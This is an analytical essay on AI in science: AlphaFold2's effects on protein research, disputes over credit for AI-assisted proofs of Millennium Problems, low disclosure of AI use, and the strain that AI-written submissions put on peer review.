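Suppose a follow-up on a familiar protein is worth 10 to a laboratory now and 1 as training data, while a first structure from a remote family is worth 8 now and 5 as training data. If θ is 0.2, the laboratory compares 10.2 with 9 and chooses the follow-up, even though the remote structure has the higher total value, 13 compared with 11.

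The follow-up experiments that AlphaFold2 encouraged are also useful training data. They show how proteins bind to other molecules, which is what AlphaFold3, released in 2024, predicts. But data on unfamiliar kinds of protein may become scarcer.

Nobody has measured τ, and some people close to the problem think it is small. The essayist couteiral argues in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* that slow growth in structural data is one of the lesser reasons why progress in prediction has slowed, and reports that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, does not think data are the problem. Mohnen and Gans say that their results don't show whether later systems will be better or worse.

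The fall in novel folds is also less alarming than it looks, because the estimate compares proteins that AlphaFold2 predicted well with those it predicted badly. The estimate would fall in the same way if laboratories shifted their search for new folds from the first group to the second, and that shift would give later systems more useful data. Hill and Stein found hardly any such shift, but they measured it across all structures, most of which are follow-ups.

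A funder who wants to address the externality could pay for structures from protein families that have none. The Protein Structure Initiative chose many of its targets this way, at $66,000 to $138,000 for each structure it deposited. It would be better to reward depositions than papers, because such teams publish few of their structures in journals. Companies that build prediction systems would benefit directly, so they could reasonably share the cost. A warning sign would be total depositions rising while the number of structures that are the first in their family falls.

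### Studies that found more exploration

Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion using 245,396 structures from the same archive. They grouped proteins that share at least 70 per cent of their sequence, and called a structure novel if nobody had deposited one from its group before the previous year. The novel share of projects had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. After AlphaFold2 it stopped falling, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the old trend. The change came from proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts with high confidence and from papers that cite it.

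The second clue is weaker than it looks, because a team that can work from the solved structure of a related protein needs a prediction less and so has less reason to cite one. Sun and colleagues also can't rule out a boost from laboratories reopening after the pandemic.

Sun and colleagues found a similar shift among papers that use structures without solving them. The share of these papers about genes with no experimental structure started at about 26 per cent, and by 2025 it was 5.6 percentage points above its previous trend. That is roughly a 30 per cent rise relative to papers on genes with solved structures. Hill and Stein's estimate for 2024 is close to this, though the two studies used different papers and different comparisons.

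Sun and colleagues also tested whether teams that used AlphaFold2 did worse work. Their finished structures fitted the X-ray data less well on average. But their raw data, which a prediction can't improve, were also worse, and the difference disappeared between structures with equally good raw data. These teams were working on harder proteins, so there is no sign here of the less thorough work that Duede and colleagues predict.

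*AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) compared scientists whose work built on AlphaFold2 with other structural biologists. The first group submitted structures at a rate 45 to 49 per cent higher and worked on more unusual proteins, but published only 2.5 per cent more papers. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say they can't fully separate AlphaFold2's effect from differences between the scientists who adopt it and those who don't. Google DeepMind supported the study, but Innovation Growth Lab's *Impacts of AI in Science* says the Lab kept full control of the method and the report.

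Hill and Stein summarise Qian (2026), who found that within narrow classes of protein, experimenters moved away from proteins with average confidence scores above 90, especially where few other researchers needed the structure.

### Why the results differ

| Study | What it measures | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein | Depositions to early 2024, and papers that don't report structures | Before and after; unsolved and solved proteins | Depositions flat, papers shift to unsolved proteins |
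| Mohnen and Gans | Depositions to 2025 | Well and badly predicted proteins | More follow-ups, fewer new families |
| Sun and colleagues | Novel share of projects | Actual share and earlier trend | Decline in novelty stops |
| Ampudia Vicente and Richardson | Structures and papers by scientist | Adopters and other structural biologists | More structures, and more unusual ones |
| Qian | Experimenters' choice of protein | Very well predicted proteins and others in the same class | Move away from the very well predicted |

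The studies disagree partly because they count different things. Some count papers on what proteins do, while others count experiments to find their shapes. Biologists can take up a neglected protein because AlphaFold2 has predicted its structure, but the prediction may also mean that nobody bothers to determine the structure experimentally. Hill and Stein's "floodlight" on unsolved proteins is therefore compatible with Mohnen and Gans's finding that first depositions did not rise.

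Depositions can be flat in one study and up 41 per cent in another because the second measures them against a comparison group. Mohnen and Gans's year effects remove any change shared by the whole field. If depositions went from 100 to 117 for well-covered proteins and from 100 to 83 for uncovered ones, their method would show a 41 per cent rise even though the total had not changed. Their data also run to 2025, and the effect grew over time. Hill and Stein's simple count is the better guide to whether the field as a whole is depositing more, but it needs extending to more recent years.

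The same reasoning applies to adopters. According to Sun and colleagues, about a fifth of the structures deposited in 2024 came with a paper citing AlphaFold2. If those teams deposited 45 per cent more than they would have without AlphaFold2, the extra structures would be about 6 per cent of the year's total, which is easy to miss in a count that varies from quarter to quarter.

The sharpest conflict is that Mohnen and Gans find fewer new families while Sun and colleagues find no further loss of novelty. This depends largely on how the studies measure distance. A protein that shares 60 per cent of its sequence with a solved one would normally count as novel for Sun and colleagues, who group proteins that share 70 per cent, but not as the first of its family for Mohnen and Gans, who group those that share 50 per cent. If experimenters moved to proteins only a short distance from known ones,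 both studies would be right. Sun and colleagues also compare novelty with a declining trend, whereas Mohnen and Gans's estimate for first depositions includes some of that decline. The samples differ too, because Mohnen and Gans study a curated list of proteins known before 2017, while Sun and colleagues include newer and less well-known ones.

These differences probably account for most of the disagreement, though only a study that applied both measures to the same proteins could confirm this. There is fairly good evidence that AlphaFold2 widened research on what proteins do. Whether it widened or narrowed experimental work on their shapes depends on how different a new protein must be from known ones to count as exploration.

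### Who gained from a free tool

Yu (2026), in *The Impacts of AI at Scale*, compared structural biologists with life scientists in other fields, before and after AlphaFold2. The estimates cover everyone in structural biology, whether or not they used the tool, so they avoid the bias that would arise if adopters were unusual. Structural biologists published no more papers than before, but their new projects received 10 per cent more citations. They also published 4 per cent more in high-impact journals and moved away from their earlier lines of research.

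The gap in citations between highly cited and less-cited researchers widened, and highly cited scientists were twice as likely to incorporate AlphaFold2 successfully into their work. Cumulative advantage would predict this. AlphaFold2 was free to everyone, so differences in access to it can't explain the result. The advantage may come from good experimental data, skilled colleagues, or knowing which proteins are worth studying. The Matthew effect could also have played a part.

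Lead authors of protein structure papers also had more years of experience, on average, after AlphaFold2 appeared. Newcomers may be finding it harder to lead a project, but the average would also rise if established scientists led more papers while newcomers led as many as before. A department could tell which is happening by counting its first-time lead authors each year.

AlphaFold2 changed which skills were in demand, at least for a while. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) found that structural biologists became more likely to work with computer scientists, but that this effect shrank between 2022 and 2024 as AlphaFold became easier to use. A laboratory that hires a specialist to run a new AI tool may therefore need to find that person other work within a few years.

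The people most exposed to AlphaFold2 were the scientists who wrote rival prediction programs, not the experimenters. Greener (2025) reports that CASP has struggled for funding and survives thanks to a reprieve from Google. To predict whose job a new AI tool will threaten, it helps to look for the people who do the same task as the tool, who may not be the largest or most visible group in the field.

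### What carries over to LLMs and agents

Sun and colleagues suggest asking where a tool helps most. Let *z* be a project's distance from existing knowledge, and compare the chance of success with and without AI:

r(z) = chance with AI / chance without AI

The tool draws researchers towards remote proteins if r rises with distance, and back towards familiar ones if r falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a familiar protein is worth 1, a remote one is worth 4, and both cost the same to study. Without AI, the chances of success are 60 and 10 per cent, so the familiar protein has the higher expected value, 0.6 against 0.4. If AI raises the chances to 80 and 25 per cent, the remote protein has the higher expected value, 1.0 against 0.8, even though its chance of success rose by fewer percentage points.

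AlphaFold2 shows that AI doesn't always help most where data are plentiful, contrary to the assumption in the crowding example. But the ratio leaves out the other force in Mohnen and Gans's model. A tool that makes a remote question easier to study can also make it less worth studying, because the tool has already supplied part of the answer. A funder therefore needs to know both where an LLM raises the chance of success and whether journals will still value a result that the LLM predicted.

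The lesson about bottlenecks should apply wherever research depends on physical experiments. AlphaFold2 nearly solved one stage of research, predicting protein structures, but three years later drug testing hadn't changed. Its example is a poor guide to mathematics or computer science, where agents can carry out most of the stages.

The flat number of papers generalizes least of the findings. AlphaFold2 doesn't write papers, so its effect on structural biology can't be used to test what Duede and colleagues predict about faster writing.

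AlphaFold2 also gives a confidence score for each part of a predicted structure, and novelty did not decline where confidence was high. Biologists could choose an unfamiliar protein knowing that the prediction was probably sound. LLMs give no comparable score for a hypothesis or a literature review, so researchers may stick to questions they already know well, where they can spot mistakes.

The effect of LLMs on science will also be harder to measure than that of AlphaFold2. AlphaFold2 had one release date, and an archive recorded every structure before and after it. LLMs improve every few months, and nobody records which hypotheses they suggested or which experiments researchers dropped as a result. A funder that wants equally good evidence about LLMs would have to create it, for example by giving randomly chosen laboratories early access to a new tool and asking all the laboratories, with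 or without access, to log the projects they start, including the ones they abandon.

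## Assigning credit for a result made with AI

Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for building AlphaFold2. A biologist who uses one of its predictions to work out what a protein does still gets the credit for that finding. Credit is simple to divide in this case because the tool does one step and the biologist does the rest. It is much harder to assign when an AI system also chooses the approach, finds the key idea and writes the proof.

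To assign credit for a result made with AI, it helps to ask who posed the problem, who or what supplied the idea that made the solution work, who checked it, and who can answer for it if somebody finds an error. In an ordinary paper the same few authors do all of this, so a list of names is enough. When AI agents do part of the work, each question can have a different answer, and for some results nobody can answer for errors.

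### What the rules already settle

Many journals follow the authorship rules of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) or the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Since 2023 both have ruled out listing an AI tool as an author, because it can't take responsibility for the work. The ICMJE requires every author to contribute substantially to the study's design or data, help write or revise the paper, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for it. An LLM could arguably meet the first two conditions, but not the last.

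Both bodies also want authors to disclose how they used AI. The rules make clear who is responsible, but not how much credit the authors deserve when the idea came from the model. Under these rules, a paper could have no eligible author if nobody did more than type in the question.

Patent offices ask who conceived the invention. In 2022 a US federal appeals court held that only a human can be an inventor, ruling against Stephen Thaler, who had named his AI system as one. The UK Supreme Court reached the same conclusion in 2023. In November 2025 the US Patent and Trademark Office said it would treat AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment, and apply its usual test of whether a person had formed a definite idea of the complete invention. If an AI agent proposes a new drug molecule and a chemist only makes it, the chemist may not count as the inventor, in which case nobody can patent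 the molecule in the United States. Her employer then has a strong reason to exaggerate her contribution.

Theorems can't be patented, but a few carry prizes. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of its seven Millennium Problems. Its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires a solution to appear in a refereed publication, survive at least two years of scrutiny, and win general acceptance among mathematicians. The Institute can divide a prize among several solvers "or their heirs", so the drafters presumably had humans in mind. It pays special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on earlier published insights, and can include the people who had those insights in the award. If it can't settle who deserves the credit, it can withhold the prize.

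### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. An example of a breakdown caused by a smooth outside force would solve the problem. The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing breakdowns with rougher forces.

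Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, took up this approach as a private project, using Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. On 15 August 2026 they obtained a breakdown under a smooth force for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, and had checked it in Lean a week later.

OpenAI gives its side in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Problems, and they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. They gave different groups of agents different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, with and without a force. About 100 agents solved the unforced Euler problem in roughly 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler solution, and used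 Codex to pass the best insights between groups. About 88 hours after the launch, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it in Lean.

The two sides spoke on 6 September. By Buckmaster's account, OpenAI offered either to publish the day after he and Alpöge posted their Euler result, or to let Buckmaster alone write the Navier–Stokes paper, acknowledging that OpenAI's model had solved the problem. Buckmaster says that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wanted Alpöge left off the paper. Bubeck says it seemed inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's proof. OpenAI says it offered a joint announcement recognising the pair's priority. Buckmaster refused, and Scientific American reports that he posted the pair's results, with his account of events, at 11:58 p.m. on 7 September. OpenAI published the next day.

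Buckmaster says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used his work, and he does not accuse it of doing so. He became suspicious when he heard that OpenAI's proof used a force, because hardly anyone else was taking that approach. He had also been putting his drafts into Codex throughout the project. According to Scientific American, he says Bubeck told him the model had no access to his prompts but would not say whether it had been trained on user data.

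OpenAI says that none of its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before they released it. It also says it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from their use of its products helped to improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. Smithsonian magazine quotes a firmer denial, that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system. The statements can both be true, because the firmer one covers only the two months before early September. That period includes the breakthrough of 15 August but not the earlier part of the project, when the pair were already using Codex.

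### Evidence that would settle it

Access logs could show whether an employee or an agent read the pair's drafts. OpenAI could give an outside auditor the logs for both accounts, along with every prompt its researchers sent to the agents and when they sent it. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all the prompts and later the proof. This material would help show what the agents were told, but not what the model had learned in training.

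For the training question, the auditor would need the privacy settings on the pair's accounts and a list of the data used to train the model and its predecessors. If the list contained none of their sessions, that would settle this part of the complaint. Otherwise, someone would still have to find out whether the sessions mattered.

OpenAI's use of a force is weak evidence of copying. OpenAI says it assigned groups of agents to every version of the problem, so some were bound to try the forced ones. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, so they may have found Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers on their own. Stronger evidence would be an unusual lemma, an odd choice of parameters or a mistake that appears in both OpenAI's proof and the pair's private drafts but not in any published paper. OpenAI says the proofs differ significantly, and specialists can compare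 what the two sides have released.

The rumour influenced OpenAI, which says it began its search on the day it heard. Human mathematicians also react to rumours, but few can put 10,000 agents on a problem the same day, so a researcher may now lose far more of their lead when a rumour about their work spreads.

Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa would deserve much of the credit whatever the audit found. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on the pair's strategy, and that Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, regards Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa as the heroes of the story. Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. The main text of OpenAI's announcement mentions neither Córdoba nor Martínez-Zoroa.

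OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize, but this may make little difference, because the Clay rules have no procedure for claiming one. The Institute takes no submissions and decides for itself which solutions to consider. Because of the two-year wait, it can't pay anyone for Navier–Stokes before late 2028.

By then the Institute will have more than one proof to consider. In November 2026, according to Terence Tao, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that Navier–Stokes solutions can break down with no outside force. A force of zero is smooth, so a theorem of this kind also answers the forced version of the question. OpenAI was first to solve the problem as the Institute wrote it, but Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to prove the stronger result. The priority rule does not settle which of these achievements is the discovery.

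The race also hurt the quality of the work. Buckmaster had wanted several more weeks to make the AI-generated proofs readable, and apologised for publishing an Euler paper that he called "AI slop". Hill and Stein's model predicts such haste when a rival may be about to finish.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. Until they know, a research group should put unfinished ideas only into services whose contracts rule out training on them, and keep its own dated copies of prompts and drafts, though neither precaution protects it against rumours.

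### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note. The facts are largely undisputed, but it is still hard to say whose proof it is.

Alpöge chose the problem and says he had hoped to work on it since he was a student. He also chose the starting point, which combined two ideas from a simpler setting, and guided the search to a similar situation for the real problem. From then on, he says, Claude far outpaced him.

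Accounts differ on who had the decisive idea. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge credits Claude with using a chain of operations called theta lifts to imitate multiplicity, a property with no obvious meaning for whole numbers. Alpöge's own wording, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, differs slightly. He writes that ideas from the simpler setting led "us" to examine such chains, and credits Claude with proposing how long the chain should be. Maier's summary, written in good faith within days of the note, moved some of the credit from the pair to the model.

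Some of the credit may also belong to a rival company. Mowshowitz points out that Alpöge's timeline starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October. If the Clay Institute decides that the proof depends crucially on that result, it will have to consider whether anyone deserves a share for it.

The checking was unusually thorough. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code and got the same proof file. Volunteers used two separate tools to confirm that the theorem is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. They then ran the proof through several independent checkers, including two that are formally proven to reject false proofs. The communities certified the result the day after its release. Lean checked the proof line by line, but people still had to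 make sure that the formal statement matched the hypothesis as mathematicians understand it.

Nobody can yet explain the whole proof. Maier writes that this includes Alpöge, who says he hasn't mastered large parts of it. He and Claude drafted a version in ordinary prose, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he chose not to publish it. An author who can't explain a proof can still promise to investigate errors, which is what the ICMJE asks. The proof checker makes the risk of an error tiny in this case, but in a field without one, nobody could answer for a paper that its author couldn't explain.

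The people who welcomed the proof divided the credit differently. The Lean and Mathlib communities congratulated Alpöge on his achievement, while Mowshowitz put Claude's name first in his title. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) credits Alpöge only with announcing that a proof had been found. The Institute says the principles behind its rules still hold, including the broad acceptance that comes from understanding. So it will probably wait until mathematicians can explain the proof, and those who do may be able to claim some credit too.

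### Whether to call an AI system the discoverer

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a biology finding by 950 agents. The best argument for calling such agents the discoverers is accuracy. A team of Claude agents wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. Anthropic reported that humans occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem, so it would be false to say that those humans wrote the proof.

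Some people would reply that a discoverer must produce the answer, recognise that it matters, and defend it when others object. This matters more in biology, because people usually have to vouch for the experiments. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell the systems they describe, and a headline that names the product as the discoverer is good advertising. Calling the model the discoverer can also obscure the contributions of earlier scientists whose work it learned from, much as the phrase "OpenAI's proof" obscures those of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

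The two sides mean different things by credit. If credit describes how a result came about, leaving out the AI misleads the reader. If credit is a reward that helps people get jobs and grants, the AI has no use for it. A journal can therefore name the system in the account of the work and keep the rewards for people. Anthropic came close to this in August 2026, when Claude was asked to work on the Riemann hypothesis and accidentally found a different result about the zeta function. Anthropic said that Claude had found the result, Alpöge and Ralph Furman had examined it, and Eric Easley had worked with Claude on the Lean version. An account this detailed tells readers who did what without settling whether Claude was the "discoverer".

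### How few researchers disclose AI use

Any account of what AI contributed to a result depends on researchers reporting its use honestly, and so far few mention it. In 2025 Yongyuan He and Yi Bu examined the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, or 0.1 per cent, disclosed AI use. In their larger sample of journals, 70 per cent had an AI policy, and most of these policies required disclosure. AI-assisted writing grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one.

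The 0.1 per cent figure doesn't measure rule-breaking, since some of the authors used no AI and some journals don't require disclosure for language editing. The American Association for Cancer Research has better evidence of rule-breaking. A detector it ran on submissions to its journals flagged AI-written text in 23 per cent of abstracts in 2024. The association's policy required authors to disclose AI use, but fewer than a quarter of those whose abstracts were flagged had done so. Detectors make mistakes, but about three in four of these flags would have to be wrong to explain the gap between flags and disclosures.

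Researchers have a good reason to keep quiet about using AI. In 13 experiments published in 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people trust someone less after learning that they used AI. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16 per cent when the professor admitted using it for grading. People lost more trust when somebody else exposed the AI use than when the user admitted it. The experiments didn't involve journal referees, who may be more forgiving, particularly now that so many of them use AI themselves.

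These findings suggest why disclosure rules fail. Suppose that admitting AI use lowers trust in an author by 16 points and that being found out would lower it by 24 (the second figure is invented). An author would then expect to lose less trust by keeping quiet, unless the chance of being found out is above two thirds. Honest authors lose the full 16 points, and a committee comparing two candidates may prefer the one who hid more AI use.

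### Dividing credit by who was needed

Economists have a standard way to divide credit for a joint result, called the Shapley value after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. It supposes that the contributors arrive one at a time, and gives each of them credit for what their arrival adds, averaged over every possible order. The example below is invented.

Suppose a result is worth 1 and needs both a model that can solve the problem and a person who knows how to pose it. If there is only one such person, whichever of the two arrives second completes the result and gets the credit. Each arrives second in half of the possible orders, so averaging the credit over those orders gives the person and the model half each.

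Now suppose that either Ann or Ben could have posed the question. The two of them and the model can arrive in six orders. The model completes the result in the four orders where at least one person arrives before it, so it gets two thirds of the credit. Ann completes it only when the model comes first and she comes second, which is one order in six, so she gets one sixth. Ben gets one sixth for the same reason.

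More generally, if *n* people could pose the question and *m* equally good models could solve it, the people together get

*m* / (*n* + *m*)

and the models get the rest.

| People who could pose the question | Models that could solve it | Share of all the models | Share of each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 17% |
| 10 | 1 | 91% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 3 | 25% | 75% |
| 10 | 3 | 77% | 2.3% |

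In this calculation, each contributor's share of the credit depends on how hard they would be to replace. A person who asks a question no one else would think to ask gets most of the credit if several companies have models that can answer it. A person who pastes a famous open problem into a chat window gets almost none, because anyone could have done so. If only one company has a strong enough model, its system gets at least half the credit for any result, so credit depends partly on access to agents and computing power.

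The same method shows why a rerun would matter in the Navier–Stokes case. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model has a 90 per cent chance of success with an earlier published idea and a 20 per cent chance without it. The model's share is the average of 0.2 and 0.9, which is 0.55, and the idea's is the average of 0 and 0.7, which is 0.35. The earlier mathematicians therefore deserve 0.35 out of 0.9, or 39 per cent of the credit. If the model's chance without the idea were 80 per cent, they would deserve 6 per cent. An AI company could estimate these chances by running its agents without the relevant papers, though a model trained on the papers would first need retraining without them.

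The Shapley value has serious drawbacks as a way to hand out rewards. If only Ann asks the question, Ben still gets one sixth for something he never did, whereas the priority rule gives him nothing. The method also ignores effort and responsibility, and it depends on what would have happened without each contributor, which nobody can observe. It is more useful to a hiring committee as a prompt to ask how many other people could have got this result from the same model.

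### Choosing a scheme

The simplest scheme treats AI like a spellchecker, which nobody mentions. It needs no paperwork and leaves the authors responsible for everything, which suits language editing and routine code. But if a model chose the statistical tests or supplied the main hypothesis and the paper doesn't mention it, readers lack information they need to judge the paper, and committees will overrate the authors.

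Under graded disclosure, authors tick a box for how much they used AI. The four levels could be no AI or only language help, help with code and analysis, a substantial part of the ideas, and work done mostly by agents. Readers can take this in at a glance, but the levels overlap, nobody checks the answers, and authors who answer honestly are trusted less. A journal can reduce this loss of trust by asking every author at submission and withholding the answers from referees until they have reported. The scheme has failed if nearly everyone ticks the lowest box while detectors and surveys suggest heavy use.

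A contribution statement lists who did what. Many journals already use a standard list of fourteen roles, called CRediT, for human authors. A statement for AI-assisted work could answer the four questions in four sentences. Some researchers already come close. When Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026, Alpöge thanked a colleague for suggesting the problem and Claude for the work, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Authors write these statements themselves and may overstate their own part, so a journal should be able to ask for the saved prompts when someone disputes one. If every paper has the same statement, that is a sign that authors have stopped taking them seriously.

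The Nobel Prize for AlphaFold2 is a precedent for crediting developers, but it rewarded people for building the tool, and they didn't become co-authors of every paper that used it. Companies already charge for their models. Buckmaster says he paid OpenAI a large bill out of his research funds, and it would be odd for a supplier to collect both the fee and the credit. Routinely crediting developers would also concentrate recognition in a few companies, as cumulative advantage would predict. The case for credit is stronger when a company's own staff choose the problem and steer the agents, as OpenAI's did, and then those people should be named.

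The last option is to give credit for discoveries less weight. Mathematicians disagree about how far to go. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of the University of Oxford argues that mathematics exists to increase public knowledge, so nobody should reserve problems for humans to protect a familiar way of working. He compares doing so to cancer researchers refusing a quick cure because they value their experiments. He also thinks the history of mathematics is full of scooping, and he wants to separate complaints about competition, which he regards as normal, from complaints about missing attribution and breaches of confidence. In his view, OpenAI did nothing wrong by joining the race after hearing a rumour, but using private drafts would have been wrong.

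Kit Yates focuses more on changing what the profession rewards. Yates (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, wants mathematicians to rethink how they judge which questions and answers matter, with humans back at the centre. A week later, Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, predicted that people would remember the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans at this work. If that is right, being first to a proof is weaker evidence of a mathematician's ability than it used to be. Juhász notes that journals and prizes have long favoured people who solve old problems over those who build theories, though he warns that AI may soon be good at theories too.

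Giving less credit for discoveries would weaken the races that produced Buckmaster's unreadable paper, but it would also weaken the useful incentives of the priority rule, and departments would still need some basis for hiring. The case for moving some credit from finding results to explaining them is strongest in fields where agents can already do most of the work, and the Clay Institute's insistence on human understanding also supports this shift. For most journals and departments, contribution statements seem the best choice for now, with no disclosure required for language editing. They are the only one of the five schemes that records all four answers, which a committee will need if it later decides to reward people differently.

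## Judging papers, grants and people when text is cheap to produce

Even when a committee knows who did what, it has to decide whether the work is good. An editor with 250 submissions a year can't check them all closely, so she relies partly on how much care seems to have gone into a paper. But an LLM can produce in minutes the fluent prose, long literature review and tidy tables that used to take weeks of work.

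### Why effort used to carry information

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed that a difficult action can reveal something hidden about a person, as long as it is harder for some people than for others. A convincing paper works like this, because it is easier to write for someone with good data than for someone who has to hide gaps in theirs.

In this invented example, acceptance is worth 2 units of effort to any author. A convincing submission takes a strong author 1 unit and a weak author 3, so only strong authors submit, and the editor can infer that anyone who submits is strong. Then AI cuts the effort to 0.5 units for strong authors and 1 for weak ones. Both now gain by submitting, so the editor learns nothing from who submits. Weak authors still need twice as much effort as strong ones, but that effort no longer exceeds the reward.

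Referees can deter some weak authors by accepting only a share of weak papers. A weak author submits when twice that share exceeds the effort of writing the paper. Before AI, writing took so much effort that weak authors would not submit at any acceptance rate. Now they submit whenever the rate is above one half, so referees have to deter weak authors whom the effort of writing used to keep away.

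The editor could instead demand three times as much work per paper. The costs would become 1.5 and 3, and weak authors would stay away again, but referees would have three times as much to read. Achim (2026) models this problem in *The Verification Bottleneck*. In the model, researchers know how good their work is, but the editor sees only its scope, meaning how ambitious and extensive it is. She decides how closely reviewers check each paper, and reviewers offer more time when each hour establishes more knowledge. As papers get easier to produce, she has to demand ever larger ones to keep weak researchers from imitating strong ones. She also has to have strong papers reviewed less closely than they deserve, because close review is part of what attracts imitators.

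Achim assumes that AI makes research easier to produce but doesn't make it easier for reviewers to supply their time. Beyond a certain point, making research still easier to produce means that even the best possible editor establishes no more knowledge, and perhaps less, because reviewers see less come of their time and offer fewer hours. This would never happen if the editor could observe quality directly. Achim finds that better checking tools or better initial screening would ease the problem.

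Well-written text was also an unfair signal of quality. A chemist with excellent data and poor English had to work much harder to write a paper. Making text easy to produce therefore removes a bad barrier along with a useful one.

### More preprints, and a signal that reversed

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints came from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law). To detect LLM use, the team asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared its word choices with those in the originals. They counted an author as an adopter from the first paper that looked LLM-assisted, and compared the author's output before and after adoption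 with that of similar authors who had not adopted LLMs.

LLM adopters' output rose by 36.2 per cent on arXiv, 52.9 per cent on bioRxiv and 59.8 per cent on SSRN. Adopters with Asian names at Asian institutions gained most, with increases ranging from 43.0 per cent on arXiv to 89.3 per cent on bioRxiv. Those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries gained between 23.7 and 46.2 per cent. Names are a crude guide to someone's first language, but the pattern fits the idea that LLMs mainly make it easier to write in English.

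These gains are probably overstated. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an objection by Renault and colleagues that an author who is writing more papers has more chances to write one that the detector flags, so the date of "adoption" tends to fall in a productive period. In Renault's simulations, similar jumps in output appeared even when LLMs had no effect. The design therefore can't measure how much LLMs change output, though they may still change it.

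Kusumegi and colleagues also looked at whether polished writing indicates a paper's quality. They measured complexity with the Flesch Reading Ease score, which falls as words and sentences get longer, and used publication in a journal or conference by June 2024 as a sign of quality. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of LLM use, but a lower chance among LLM-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, showed the same reversal.

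An editor can't be sure which papers are LLM-assisted, so she can now learn little from complex prose. The reason for the reversal is less clear. Authors may be developing their papers less thoroughly, as Duede and colleagues predict, or writing up weak projects they would once have dropped. Reviewers may also dislike the style.

### What one journal's editors saw

Preprints don't show which papers journals reject, but Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) had access to rejected papers as editors of the management journal *Organization Science*. For *More Versus Better*, they ran the AI detector Pangram on 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026. Submissions in 2024 and 2025 were 42 per cent higher than in 2022 and 2023. Submissions with little or no AI writing fell, so AI-assisted papers more than account for the rise. Some researchers would have submitted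 anyway and only changed how they write, so the detector alone can't show how much of the growth AI caused.

The table shows what happened to papers submitted after ChatGPT's release, grouped by the AI score of the abstract.

| AI score | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
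| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Papers with an AI score above 30 per cent made up a quarter of submissions, 18 per cent of the papers that went to reviewers and 11 per cent of the invitations to revise. The editors screened out most of the weak ones, but the rest still took up reviewers' time. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the AI score no longer predicted rejection. Heavy AI use therefore seems to be more common among authors whose papers do badly anyway, and it may not make a given paper worse.

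The journal kept up by recruiting, going from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to 60, all volunteers. Some deputies now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. More than 30 per cent of reviews show some AI writing. AI-written reviews focused more on theory and less on data than other reviews of the same paper. The AI-written reviews had no measurable effect on decisions, probably because editors ignored them.

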